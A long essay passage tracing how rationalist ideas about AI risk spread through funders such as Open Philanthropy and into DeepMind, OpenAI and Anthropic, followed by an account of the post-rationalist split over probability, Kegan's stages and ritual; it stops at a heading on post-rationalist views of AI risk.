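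Tallinn later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Thiel's reasons for funding the Singularity Institute are less clear. Karnofsky doubted that Thiel agreed with the institute in his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had watched Thiel speak at Summits and thought he wanted faster innovation in general and might be paying for the conference rather than the theory. Thiel's later remarks seem to support that guess. According to recordings that Gizmodo reported on, Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" in a September 2025 lecture and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

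### Fiction, blogs and workshops

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free serial novel in which Harry is raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. It presented much the same habits of thought as the Sequences to readers who would not have read an essay on Bayes' theorem, and many rationalists say it led them to LessWrong. The evidence for its influence inside the labs is mostly recollections like these, which are a biased sample because people who read the book and forgot it have no reason to write about it.

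Slate Star Codex introduced the argument about AI to people who liked Alexander's essays on medicine or politics. His 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" described how competition can push everyone into an outcome that nobody wants, which is roughly the position Coxon's former colleagues think they are in. The blog's reader surveys can show how many readers work with computers, but only a survey of a lab's staff could show how many of them read the blog and whether those who did were worried about AI before they read it.

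The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) worked on a much smaller scale. It began in 2012 as an offshoot of the institute, and by early 2020 it had run about 60 workshops that taught people to notice their biases and change their habits. It also taught classes for the Thiel Fellowship, and Tallinn paid for some Estonian students to attend its workshops. In 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who work on AI risk. The evidence of its effects is weak. CFAR ran a randomised trial with 50 participants and found that those who attended became less neurotic and more confident in their own abilities, but the trial relied on questionnaires sent to participants and their loved ones, and the results do not show whether anyone came to fear AI. Some alumni later became fierce critics.

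### Bostrom and Oxford

Nick Bostrom, who had been on the Extropians' mailing list with Yudkowsky, later became a philosopher at Oxford. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained how machines might surpass people, why their goals could be lethal, and why they would be hard to control. Much of it was familiar to LessWrong readers, but it was published by a university press and included definitions, references and admissions of doubt.

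The book reached people the institute had not. Musk recommended it publicly in August 2014. Altman praised it in an essay the following February, ten months before the two announced OpenAI. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's values with ours was a problem.

The argument also reached academics with quite different politics. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the Barcelona ecologist Pueyo traced the discussion's division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones to Yudkowsky's work of 2001. Pueyo accepted that such machines might arrive, but objected that Bostrom and others treated the danger as a technical fault when it was also political. He imagined superintelligent firms that do exactly what an unregulated market rewards, competing to keep as much of their output as possible after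 wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes. Wages fall to whatever keeps workers alive, or to nothing if machines replace them. Firms that pay their owners lose out to firms that don't, so the rich eventually suffer too. The article is evidence of where the terms of the debate came from, and it shows that a reader could take those terms from Yudkowsky and Bostrom without adopting their diagnosis.

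### Karnofsky's change of mind

The best-documented case of persuasion is that of Holden Karnofsky, who had reason to be skeptical because GiveWell recommended charities with measurable results and the Singularity Institute had none. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account from 2016, he describes meeting the institute's supporters in 2007. He found the topic fascinating and enjoyed the blog Overcoming Bias and the way these people argued, but he suspected that his liking for their language was a weakness. He thought they had accomplished little, and he assumed that an idea with so few expert supporters probably had something wrong with it, even if he couldn't say what.

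GiveWell (2010) published an early version of this position on its blog. Karnofsky wrote that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but he thought donors could do more good elsewhere. In 2012, after supporters kept asking him to evaluate the institute, he posted the critique on LessWrong. He had three main objections to the institute's argument.

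**A "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a seemingly airtight argument that its goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check that argument. He still put the chance that switching on the superintelligence would lead to disaster at more than 90 per cent. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. They can then repair the system and try again, whereas the institute was proposing to stake the world on an untested theory.

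**Karnofsky argued that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.** Both kinds of program can begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then performs the action, while a tool displays it and lets the user decide. Google Maps, for example, ranks the routes and leaves the driver to choose one. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked as a tool, that a superhuman version probably could too, and that the institute had simply assumed otherwise.

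He had already raised this idea with Tallinn, who replied by email that such a tool would be unstable because someone could write a short program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and carried out the answer. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about what its human user might want, and he didn't see how a theory of Friendliness would help with that.

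Both men were partly right. The first popular language models mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected. Companies then gave them browsers, computers and permission to act, because customers wanted them to do work as well as give advice. In 2012 Karnofsky thought a programmer who "unleashed" a powerful agent would be defying the conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and he underestimated how ordinary releasing such agents would come to seem.

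**The scenario was too specific.** It required a sudden jump to general intelligence and a design to which the institute's theory would apply. Karnofsky expected ordinary AI tools to transform the world first, and he thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to look meaningless or unimportant. He also argued that the makers of Apple's assistant Siri could only judge its intelligence by how helpful it was, so making a system work might also give it goodwill. Modern chatbots give this some support, since companies train them to be helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares's later argument about sucralose is an answer to this point.

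Karnofsky also doubted the organisation. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, or about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Its supporters believed they were unusually rational, but he thought they had few achievements to support that belief. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but thought that writing enjoyable essays about rationality didn't prove the writer was rational, just as writing essays about basketball wouldn't prove he could play. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation, and noted that the institute's own leaders rejected it too. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered.

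Four years later Karnofsky was advocating for the cause. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the crucial puzzle was why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to give them. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular refutation in mind.

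Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received much praise, and its critics did not impress him. He saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the experts had no hidden counterarguments. He did not take the cautious open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's views. He now thought the experts had been silent because no academic field was responsible for the subject.

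Karnofsky's change of mind was reasonable, but most of the evidence behind it was about people rather than machines. Learning that the experts had no good reply removed his main reason for doubt but didn't give him a reason to believe. He also had some technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. He admitted that a changing social circle had played a part, though he thought it was minor. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who had come from FHI. It is hard for anyone to judge how much their housemates have influenced them, and Karnofsky deserves some credit for raising the possibility.

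The change mattered because he had money to direct. GiveWell's experimental arm had become Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that gave its leaders' judgements unusual weight. It had helped to fund the Future of Life Institute's research programme in 2015, alongside Musk. In March 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI. That October it gave $3.75 million over three years to the institute he had told donors to avoid, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Beckstead investigated that grant. Two more grants to MIRI, in 2019 and 2020, added about $9.8 million. The three grants together came to less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI.

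### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Kleske's claim that the three labs share an intellectual origin in the rationalist movement holds better for some of them than for others.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The usual story is that they met a backer through Yudkowsky. An unattributed text on LittleSis, a website that maps connections between powerful people, says Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing there. Alton's *The end is nigh* says more cautiously that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing the founders to their first funder. The two accounts agree, but both may be repeating an earlier one.

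A small detail in Karnofsky's critique is arguably better evidence of intellectual contact. He noticed that Legg had commented on one of Yudkowsky's old posts, apparently imagining something like a tool AI. So a future founder of DeepMind had been reading Yudkowsky and arguing with him. But Legg had also written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. Even without LessWrong, both would very likely have wanted to build AGI, though it is less certain that they would have found an investor so soon.

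The argument about AI catastrophe directly influenced OpenAI's founders. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom, Musk said he was afraid, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start the company, as Alton reports. Effective altruism's funding came too late to explain why the company existed, which is the part of the story people most often get wrong. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its grant of $30 million over three years fifteen months after OpenAI opened with pledges of a billion dollars. The grant did bring real influence over the young company, since it gave Karnofsky a seat on the board and a share in overseeing safety and governance.

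The argument reached Anthropic through friends and family. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found the company in 2021. The Standard reports that Karnofsky was once Dario's roommate and is now married to Daniela, and that Dario says he is not part of EA. Dario advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round of investment, and Sam Bankman-Fried was another early investor. According to his biography at Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models.

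Older evidence supports Amodei's denial, although a chief executive in 2026 has reasons to keep his distance from a movement that the White House is attacking. Amodei was on Karnofsky and Tallinn's call in 2011, ten years before Anthropic existed. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, he said, or it might look very different from what they expected.

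He had heard the argument early, from one of its most committed supporters, and was not immediately convinced. He changed his mind later, perhaps because of his friends, his years of building models, or both. Anthropic's founding purpose is recognisably a version of the concern he heard about on that call. He could truthfully deny belonging to the movement and still have been greatly influenced by it.

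### Did the warnings speed up the race?

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and helped DeepMind get funding when hardly any investor would back it, and that he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and as the head of an AI company he benefits from portraying a man who wants to shut it down as an unwitting founder. But some rationalists make the same claim about Yudkowsky's influence seriously.

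Warning people that a machine could outthink humanity and take control of the future requires persuading them that such a machine is possible and that whoever builds it will have enormous power. Some listeners will conclude that nobody should build it, and others that they should build it themselves, because they are ambitious or trust themselves more than their rivals. Musk wanted OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI and started another strong competitor. Yudkowsky had refused in 2002 to race careless rivals, but he could not make his readers do the same.

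Amodei had raised this possibility in the 2011 call, saying that if people misunderstood the bomb, the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones "most likely to set off the bomb".

Defenders of the safety-minded labs reply that AI was coming anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that if everyone who worries about AI left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would eagerly fill the gap. He also rejects the charge that a careful company betrays an agreement to hold back when it joins the race. He says there is no such agreement, since some of the other companies don't believe in the risk, and he compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness. He thinks Anthropic has proved that a company can take safety seriously and still compete. Other defenders add that without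 the rationalists, AGI might have come first from a bank or from a technology company whose leaders had never thought about the danger.

Karnofsky's reply is stronger about the present than about 2010. The industry now has hundreds of billions of dollars and plenty of engineers, so a few hundred resignations might barely slow it. When DeepMind was looking for its first investor, an introduction could matter a lot. But the technical advances behind the boom came largely from elsewhere. Researchers in Toronto produced the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, and Google's staff wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models. Large companies would have used both. The warnings probably brought the race forward somewhat and changed who was leading it. Whether that was worth it depends on how many years were lost and how much more careful these leaders are than those who would otherwise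 have led, and there is no good way to measure either.

### FTX and MIRI's turn to the public

By early 2022 the cause had a second very rich patron. Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune to give away, put about $500 million of his companies' money into Anthropic. He also set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, including AI safety work, and Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to help run it. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, which did not have it because he had let his own trading firm use their deposits. The exchange went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and people who had been counting on its grants had to look elsewhere. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

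FTX's collapse is a fair argument against trusting the judgement of the people who had promoted Bankman-Fried, some of whom were asking the public to trust them about much larger matters. It is sometimes also used as an argument against the fear of AI, but it isn't one, because a thief can give money to a sound cause or an unsound one. After the collapse, calling oneself an "effective altruist" could damage one's reputation, so denials of membership made since 2022 are harder to interpret than earlier ones. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares to other investors in 2024 for far more than Bankman-Fried had paid, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

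MIRI meanwhile gave up on the plan it was founded to carry out. In 2013 it still hoped to solve the problem with mathematics. Its leaders told Karnofsky, in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), that a colleague was working on "probabilistic metamathematics", which tried to let a formal system assign probabilities to statements about itself. Yudkowsky's next task was to write a quick list of the questions that a theory of Friendliness still had to answer.

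Ten years later, millions of people were using the labs' models, and MIRI had no theory that would make them safe. During 2023 it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, a change it announced in January 2024. It continued some technical research, but its leaders now expected further AI development to end in human extinction by default. They asked governments for the kind of international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares later described in their book.

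## Why the post-rationalists broke away

The post-rationalists broke with the rationalists over how to think and live, and at first AI had little to do with it. In 2014 and 2015, while Musk and Altman were reading Bostrom, a few rationalists in Berkeley were wondering why friends who had taken classes in making better decisions did not seem to be leading better lives. These critics had read the Sequences and gone to the same parties as the other rationalists, so comparing the two groups can help show how far the rationalists' fear of AI depends on their way of reasoning.

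### A book club in Berkeley

Gordon Worley, one of the post-rationalists, describes how the group formed in *A Short History of Postrationality*, the edited transcript of a talk. At a house party, he talked with Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii about Robert Kegan, a Harvard psychologist who studies how adults' thinking matures. The three then started a book club, which met every two or three weeks and was mostly an excuse to discuss how to be a rationalist and "actually win". Mike Plotz was another important member, and Michael Valentine Smith, an instructor at CFAR, joined more fully later.

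Many of their friends had taken CFAR's training and, in Worley's words, "still kind of sucked", meaning that they were not achieving their own goals. This is an impression, and people who sign up for self-improvement may have had more to improve in the first place. The circle's explanation was that a person could work out on paper what to do and still fail to do it, and that more analysis would not help.

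The post-rationalists found the rationalists weak on the things people do well without deliberate thought, so they read books on that subject. They seem to have begun with *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual that Worley considers a book about Zen in disguise. It teaches that players who keep giving themselves instructions play worse than players who just pay attention. They also read Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre, which describes actors who put on a mask and find themselves behaving as the character. Johnstone's book got the group interested in trance, which Worley defines broadly enough to include being absorbed in driving or writing code.

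Kegan's *The Evolving Self* and *In Over Our Heads* gave the post-rationalists a theory of how people outgrow one way of thinking and acquire another. They also got the manual for his assessment interview and practised interviewing one another. The last main text was *Meaningness*, an unfinished online book by David Chapman, a Buddhist with a doctorate in AI from MIT. It gave them an account of why formal reasoning has limits.

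### Ribbonfarm and its readers

Other people were reaching similar views without living in Berkeley, and many of them had never been rationalists. They read Chapman and Venkatesh Rao's blog Ribbonfarm, where Sarah Perry was a leading contributor.

One of Ribbonfarm's favourite ideas was legibility, which Rao took from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Planners prefer a city they can understand from above, such as New York with its numbered grid, to one that grew without a plan, such as old Boston, even if its residents get around well. When planners replace an unplanned layout with a grid, they often destroy something useful that they had not noticed. A reader who absorbs this idea will be wary of anyone who wants to redesign an institution, or their own life, from first principles.

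Perry applied a similar patience to ritual. Her essay "What is Ritual?" used anthropologists' studies of apparently irrational behaviour to work out what the behaviour might be good for. In *a postrationalist syllabus*, the pseudonymous Twitter personality eigenrobot ranks Perry as the most important post-rationalist writer and Chapman as the second. eigenrobot sees Perry's attitude in a short post by Robin Hanson too, though Hanson belonged to neither camp. When an institution serves its stated purpose badly, a typical rationalist wants to fix it, while Hanson asks what other purpose it might be serving well. Both use reason, but Hanson uses it to understand the institution before deciding whether it is broken.

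Worley's history comes from memory, and other accounts correct it in places. He says he coined the word "postrationality". Readers of the transcript pointed out that Darcey Riley had published "Postrationality, Table of Contents" in 2014, and that Scott Alexander's map of the rationalist blogs from the same year already included Chapman and Ribbonfarm. Worley answered that he had forgotten Riley's post and asked people to treat his talk as a single data point. By October 2015 Chapman was using the term "postrationalism". In the *Comments on "Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence"*, he promised a post about it, nihilism and the "LessWrong exodus".

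eigenrobot's "core canon" has five entries: Perry, Chapman, Hanson, Alexander and a pseudonymous maker of image jokes. Nobody from the Berkeley circle is in it. The wider scene would probably have formed without the book club, which mattered most to its own members and to the part of CFAR that they knew. Worley may well have brought the word to his friends, but he did not bring it to the internet.

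### This part of Twitter

The two groups merged on Twitter in the later 2010s. People called the result TPOT, for "this part of Twitter", a name outsiders could not find by searching. Rationalism had developed through long essays and serious comment threads. In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), the writer Tara Isabella Burton describes post-rationalism as a mix of jokes, sincere remarks about the soul, and posts that could be read as either, with a network of private group chats behind them.

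The pandemic moved more of people's lives online and made them miss company. In September 2020 Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, posted a widely read thread that declared the "dawn of the metatribe". He meant a larger group of post-rationalists and like-minded people who were scientific but didn't think science answered everything, and who were spiritual but neither New Age nor conventionally religious. From 2022 some of TPOT also met in person at Vibecamp, a camping festival for people who mostly knew one another through Twitter.

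By then it was hard to say who belonged. Worley thinks the community became too big to be one group. eigenrobot's syllabus opens with the joke that postrationalism does not exist and never has, but post-rationalists really are hard to count.

### What probability leaves out

Chapman's disagreement with the rationalists starts with mathematics. Yudkowsky's readers learned, partly from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that probability theory extends logic to cases where people are unsure. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on Meaningness, Chapman replies that it extends only the simplest kind of logic, in which whole statements are joined with "and", "or" and "not" but not broken into parts.

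"All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" together imply "Socrates is mortal", but only because the statements have terms in common. Replacing them with the letters a, b and c removes that connection. Probability theory treats statements this way, assigning a number to each one as a whole. Expressing relations between things, such as "every vertebrate has exactly one father", requires a stronger system called predicate calculus, and logicians have not found a general way to combine it with probability.

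Some rationalists cite a theorem by Richard Cox, who argued in 1946 that any sensible method of reasoning under uncertainty must amount to probability theory. Chapman says that the theorem covers only "and", "or" and "not", and that Cox's original proof contained errors that others have had to repair. He concedes, however, that mathematicians have invented several rivals to probability theory and that, as far as he can tell, none is much use in practice.

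Chapman gives the example of an animal called Edward. According to DNA tests, there is a 99 per cent chance that Arthur is Edward's father and a 99 per cent chance that Harold is, and Arthur and Harold are almost certainly different animals. Chapman argues that probability theory alone cannot determine how much these results should weaken the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father.

bblais, in *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a rebuttal from 2016, found no problem in Chapman's essay that probability theory actually got wrong. To bblais the complaints were mostly about notation and the ambiguity of English. There is something in this. Suppose you had thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that some vertebrates have two fathers, and you judge the DNA results 1,000 times likelier if they do. The odds go from 1 to 9,999 up to 1,000 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 9 per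 cent. Once somebody has written down the hypothesis, the sum is easy.

People can assign probabilities only to possibilities they have thought of. Chapman says he was sure that every vertebrate had one father until he imagined an egg fertilised twice. A few months after writing the essay, he read about Tremblay's salamander, an all-female species that has no fathers. He could have divided his belief carefully between one father and two and still have left out the correct answer for the salamander, which is zero.

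Post-rationalists took this larger point from Chapman more than the technical one. To use probability, a person needs a model, meaning a list of what might be true and a set of categories to describe it in, and the mathematics supplies neither. Chapman illustrates the trouble with categories by giving the sentence "Alain is bald" a confidence of 0.7384261. Counting Alain's hairs would not settle the matter, because the uncertainty is about where baldness begins.

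In a chapter on probability, Chapman's later online book Meaningness lists six claims that someone might make for probabilistic methods. The weakest is that they are extremely valuable in some situations. The strongest is that they apply in all circumstances and people should always use them. Chapman accepts only the weakest. He uses the term meta-rationality for the skill of knowing which formal method to use, when and how, and he thinks this skill can't itself be a formal method.

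Rationalists had two good answers. The first was that they already knew about most of these problems. In *How can we stop talking past each other*, a LessWrong debate about Chapman, one participant says that large parts of the Sequences discuss them, including the difficulty of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner and the fact that nobody could ever finish the ideal calculation.

Yudkowsky replied that Chapman had mistaken a law for a tool. An engineer doesn't work out the entropy of every part of an engine, but no engine violates the laws of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky thinks, similarly, that any reasoning that works must approximate Bayes' theorem, whether or not the reasoner has heard of it. Chapman could accept this and still complain that it offers little help to someone who is missing the salamander.

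Rationalists and post-rationalists are closer on probability than their tone suggests. They would give similar advice about a die or a medical test, but they disagree about questions where the categories are new and nobody can list the possibilities. A rationalist will usually still estimate a probability, reasoning that a rough estimate is better than a vague feeling. A post-rationalist will suspect that the number makes the feeling look better supported than it is.

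### "Rationality is winning"

Yudkowsky had an answer to post-rationality in a 2008 essay, several years before the movement had a name. The essay discussed a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Many decision theorists say you should take both, because the money is already there or it isn't. Yudkowsky observed that people who take one box leave as millionaires. He argued that if your theory of rational choice makes you envy someone else's choice, you should make that choice and find a better theory.

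This led to the saying that rationality is the art of winning. If intuition or meditation helps people get what they want, a rationalist should adopt it, and it becomes part of rationality. On this view, nothing that works can be outside rationality. Worley says he has heard this objection many times.

He agrees that such a definition is available but complains that it doesn't describe how rationalists behave. One participant in the LessWrong debate described the post-rationalists' case similarly, as the complaint that rationalists say they would drop their method for a better one but never do. The same participant was equally critical of the post-rationalists, saying that they believe they have found the better method, can't explain it to anyone who lacks it, and treat a request for an explanation as proof of immaturity.

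The definition protects rationality from criticism by giving the word very little content. If medicine means whatever cures people, no treatment can be an alternative to medicine, but a patient still needs to know which treatment to take. Similarly, the definition doesn't answer the Berkeley circle's question of whether people who practise what CFAR and LessWrong teach do better than they would have otherwise.

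Post-rationalists have not answered that question about themselves either. When somebody at the talk asked whether the group had measured its own winning, Worley said no. He rates an average day of his life fifteen years ago at three or four out of ten and an average day now at nine. He says he used to be depressed and anxious, and that thinking about it arguably made it worse. He gives rationality some of the credit for his recovery and post-rationality more, though he says much of the post-rationality was Buddhism. Being fifteen years older may also explain some of the change. His account is about as good as the evidence for CFAR or for most self-help.

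### Are rationalists secretly positivists?

Logical positivism was a philosophical movement of the early twentieth century. Its members held that a statement means something only if it is true by definition or if observation could test it, and they hoped to rebuild all knowledge from such statements. The project failed, partly because the rule itself is neither true by definition nor testable by observation.

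Worley argues that a typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist". He thinks rationalists believe, without quite noticing, that a good enough model could describe the world completely and that more thought and mathematics will produce one. He concedes that many will say positivism is obviously wrong, but he thinks they still act as if it were right.

Worley draws here on a more general argument from his earlier *Outline of Metarationality*, where he writes that metarationality's core belief concerns the circularity of knowledge. To tell which beliefs are true, you need a standard, and to know that the standard is reliable, you need some true beliefs to check it against. He concludes that reasoning ultimately rests on what people care about, and that reason can't supply this foundation itself.

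In 2008, Yudkowsky had denied being a positivist. He gave the example of a chocolate cake that forms by chance in the middle of the Sun and instantly dissolves. Nobody could ever test whether this has happened, but he thought the claim was meaningful and almost certainly false. But Worley's charge is about behaviour, so quoting the founder doesn't refute it. Worley admits that he sometimes has to psychologise people to make the argument, and it is very hard for people to disprove that they hold a belief they sincerely deny.

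A reader who commented on Worley's talk asked how much the failure of positivism matters, since schools teach algebra exactly as they did before Gödel showed that mathematics has limits. The reader also compared turning to an old religion because positivism failed to believing Genesis because physicists can't say what caused the Big Bang. Worley replied that the limits usually don't matter but sometimes do. His example was trying to prove that an AI's aims fit human flourishing, which would require people to formalise ideas they normally leave unstated. The reader's comparison is a fair warning, because circularity is a problem for every source of knowledge, including both Bayes' theorem and Zen.

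Chapman has said that by "rationalists" he means a tradition that runs from the ancient Greeks to the positivists, and not mainly the people on LessWrong. He considers much of their best work meta-rational. Several people in the LessWrong debate concluded that the dispute was a confusion over a word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, has argued that the field of rationality has no agreed theory yet, so there is nothing definite for anyone to have gone beyond.

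That is rather generous to Chapman. His essay on probability ends with a dialogue in which a "Pop Bayesian", a type common on LessWrong but unknown in ancient Greece, waves a fork and insists that it is a faster-than-light starship. In a later discussion, *On "Geeks, MOPs, and Sociopaths"*, one reader asked where Chapman was meeting self-described rationalists who had no connection with LessWrong. Another replied that university science departments and engineering firms were full of positivists who didn't know the word. If so, Chapman's criticism applies to far more technology workers than have read Yudkowsky, and it tells us less about what distinguishes those who have.

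### Kegan's stages

With Kegan's theory, the circle could explain why clever people disagreed with them. In Kegan's account, people at each stage of development see the world through a perspective they can't yet examine, and they grow up by becoming able to examine it.

Chapman's summary, *Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence*, covers three adult stages. At stage 3, people can examine their own desires, but they are defined by their relationships. At stage 4, they can examine their relationships because they have a system of principles for ranking their obligations. At stage 5, they can also examine such systems, compare them and move between them.

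Suppose a programmer's friend asks her to approve code that she knows is faulty. At stage 3, she worries about what refusing will do to the friendship. At stage 4, she knows what a reviewer owes to an employer and to a friend, and she refuses. At stage 5, she may also refuse, but she sees the review rules as one workable arrangement among several. If they keep producing such conflicts, she will work with her colleagues to change them.

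Chapman thinks that most Western adults reach stage 3 in adolescence and only a minority get to stage 4. The post-rationalists put rationalism at stage 4 and their own outlook at stage 5. This was more generous to the Sequences than it sounds, because on this theory nobody can skip stage 4. The opening post of the LessWrong debate gives the example of Ben Pace, who works on the site. He read the Sequences at 13 and for a time could reason only in their terms. The post counts this as fast development, since a teenager needs some system before he can see beyond systems, and Yudkowsky's was a good one to start with.

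Chapman also used these stages to explain recent history. He argues that the best postmodern thinkers of the 1970s and 1980s had mastered systematic thought before they criticised it, and that later students learned only the criticism. He places much of present-day culture at "stage 4.5", where people have lost faith in systems and found nothing to replace them, and he wants institutions that would help them reach stage 5. He titled his list of essays on the subject *Index to the most important knowledge in the world*. He is more modest in *A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse*, which eigenrobot considers his most influential essay among post-rationalists. There he reminds readers that the stages are a conceptual model, "not Eternal Truth".

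The obvious worry about Kegan's stages is that the people who use them always place themselves at the top. Disagreement then becomes a difference in maturity, and the other side's objections can be dismissed as signs of immaturity. One LessWrong reader joked about having reached stage 6, which Kegan had not discovered, and from which the post-rationalists' confusion was plain to see. Nothing in the way the post-rationalists used the theory rules out such a claim. Kegan's interview is supposed to provide a check, but in Berkeley friends interviewed friends, and everyone knew which answer was flattering.

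No one has shown how to move people up, either. *Gnostic Rationality*, a LessWrong post by a post-rationalist writer, admits that the writer had "not really found a reliable way" to guide others to the kind of understanding it describes, except perhaps a curriculum of Chapman's.

### The trouble with the name

Worley regretted the word "postrationality" almost at once. Someone who has learned formal reasoning and found its limits may advise a friend to trust the body more, but so may someone who never learned it and dislikes people who did. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, and the label gave the second a respectable name. Worley thinks postmodernism collapsed for the same reason.

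Admirers of Chapman have noticed the problem too. *Metarationality* (2017), a long introduction by a sympathetic blogger, insists that Chapman's work contains more than vague remarks about how systems sometimes fail, which suggests that such remarks were common.

Worley uses Chapman's theory of how subcultures die to explain what went wrong. A few creators and their devoted fans, together called "geeks", make something new. It attracts "MOPs", or members of the public, who enjoy it without contributing much. The MOPs attract "sociopaths", who exploit the crowd for money or sex and turn the original thing into a product. Chapman suggests that a scene can survive about six MOPs per geek.

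The theory is entertaining and flattering to whoever arrived first. The LessWrong writer alkjash objected that using these names prejudges the matter and that the same person can play all the roles at different times. Another reader noticed that if the rationalists are the geeks, Chapman fits the villain's role fairly well, since he offered a new teaching to people who liked the community more than they liked Yudkowsky's doctrine. Worley's own account suggests instead that the members of the Berkeley circle stopped meeting and got on with their lives because they felt they had answered their question.

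### Ritual and religion

Many of the people Burton interviewed had left rationalism or effective altruism because they were unhappy, and they hardly mentioned arguments about probability. Alterman compared his years in effective altruism to a vitamin deficiency. He had been choosing friends by how useful they would be in reducing existential risk, and had put aside creative work he considered irrational. After severe depression and a stomach illness that left him unable to work for several years, he decided that he had always needed what he had given up. He also came to think that intuition was a powerful way of finding the truth, and that rationalists ignored it because it sounded like mysticism.

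A man Burton calls Vogel lost his Christian faith as a teenager. He worked as a janitor in Seattle and ran a rationalist reading group there before Nietzsche drew him out of depression. When she met him, he wore bracelets representing Odin's ravens. Others took up Tarot, meditation, Tibetan Buddhism or rituals that a self-described radical agnostic designed for them. Leverage Research, an organisation that hired from both movements, studied whether bodyworkers and energy healers could influence people without words.

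Rationalists had felt the same longing. They already had their winter ritual, and at the one Burton attended in New York in 2018, the organisers put out candles one by one to symbolise the end of superstition, until they could not get one to go out. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, told Burton that rationalists called such longings "pica", after the disorder in which people eat dirt, often because their diet lacks something. The term implies that the longing reflects a real need but that religion is the wrong way to meet it.

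Sargeant criticized people in the scene for trying religion out "like it's recreational drugs" after noticing that religious people are more satisfied with life. Perry spoke in similar terms of ritual "micronutrients" that people might identify and find new ways to supply. Burton mainly criticizes post-rationalists for caring what a practice does for them and treating the truth of its claims as irrelevant. A Catholic who goes to Mass for her mental health, for example, misses the purpose that the other people there see in it. Some of the benefits may also depend on believing the claims.

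Praying because studies link prayer to happiness is also a rather rationalist way to go about religion. Someone who does this is still trying to win, as Yudkowsky recommended, and has only added religion to the methods they try. But these people had changed how they wanted to relate to the large problems that had once given them a purpose. Vogel told Burton that history feels out of control because people's spirits have no part in it, and they deal with it only as geopolitics or as "trying to build the right kind of AI". A person can hold this view and still expect somebody to build a dangerous AI.

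## What post-rationalists say about AI risk

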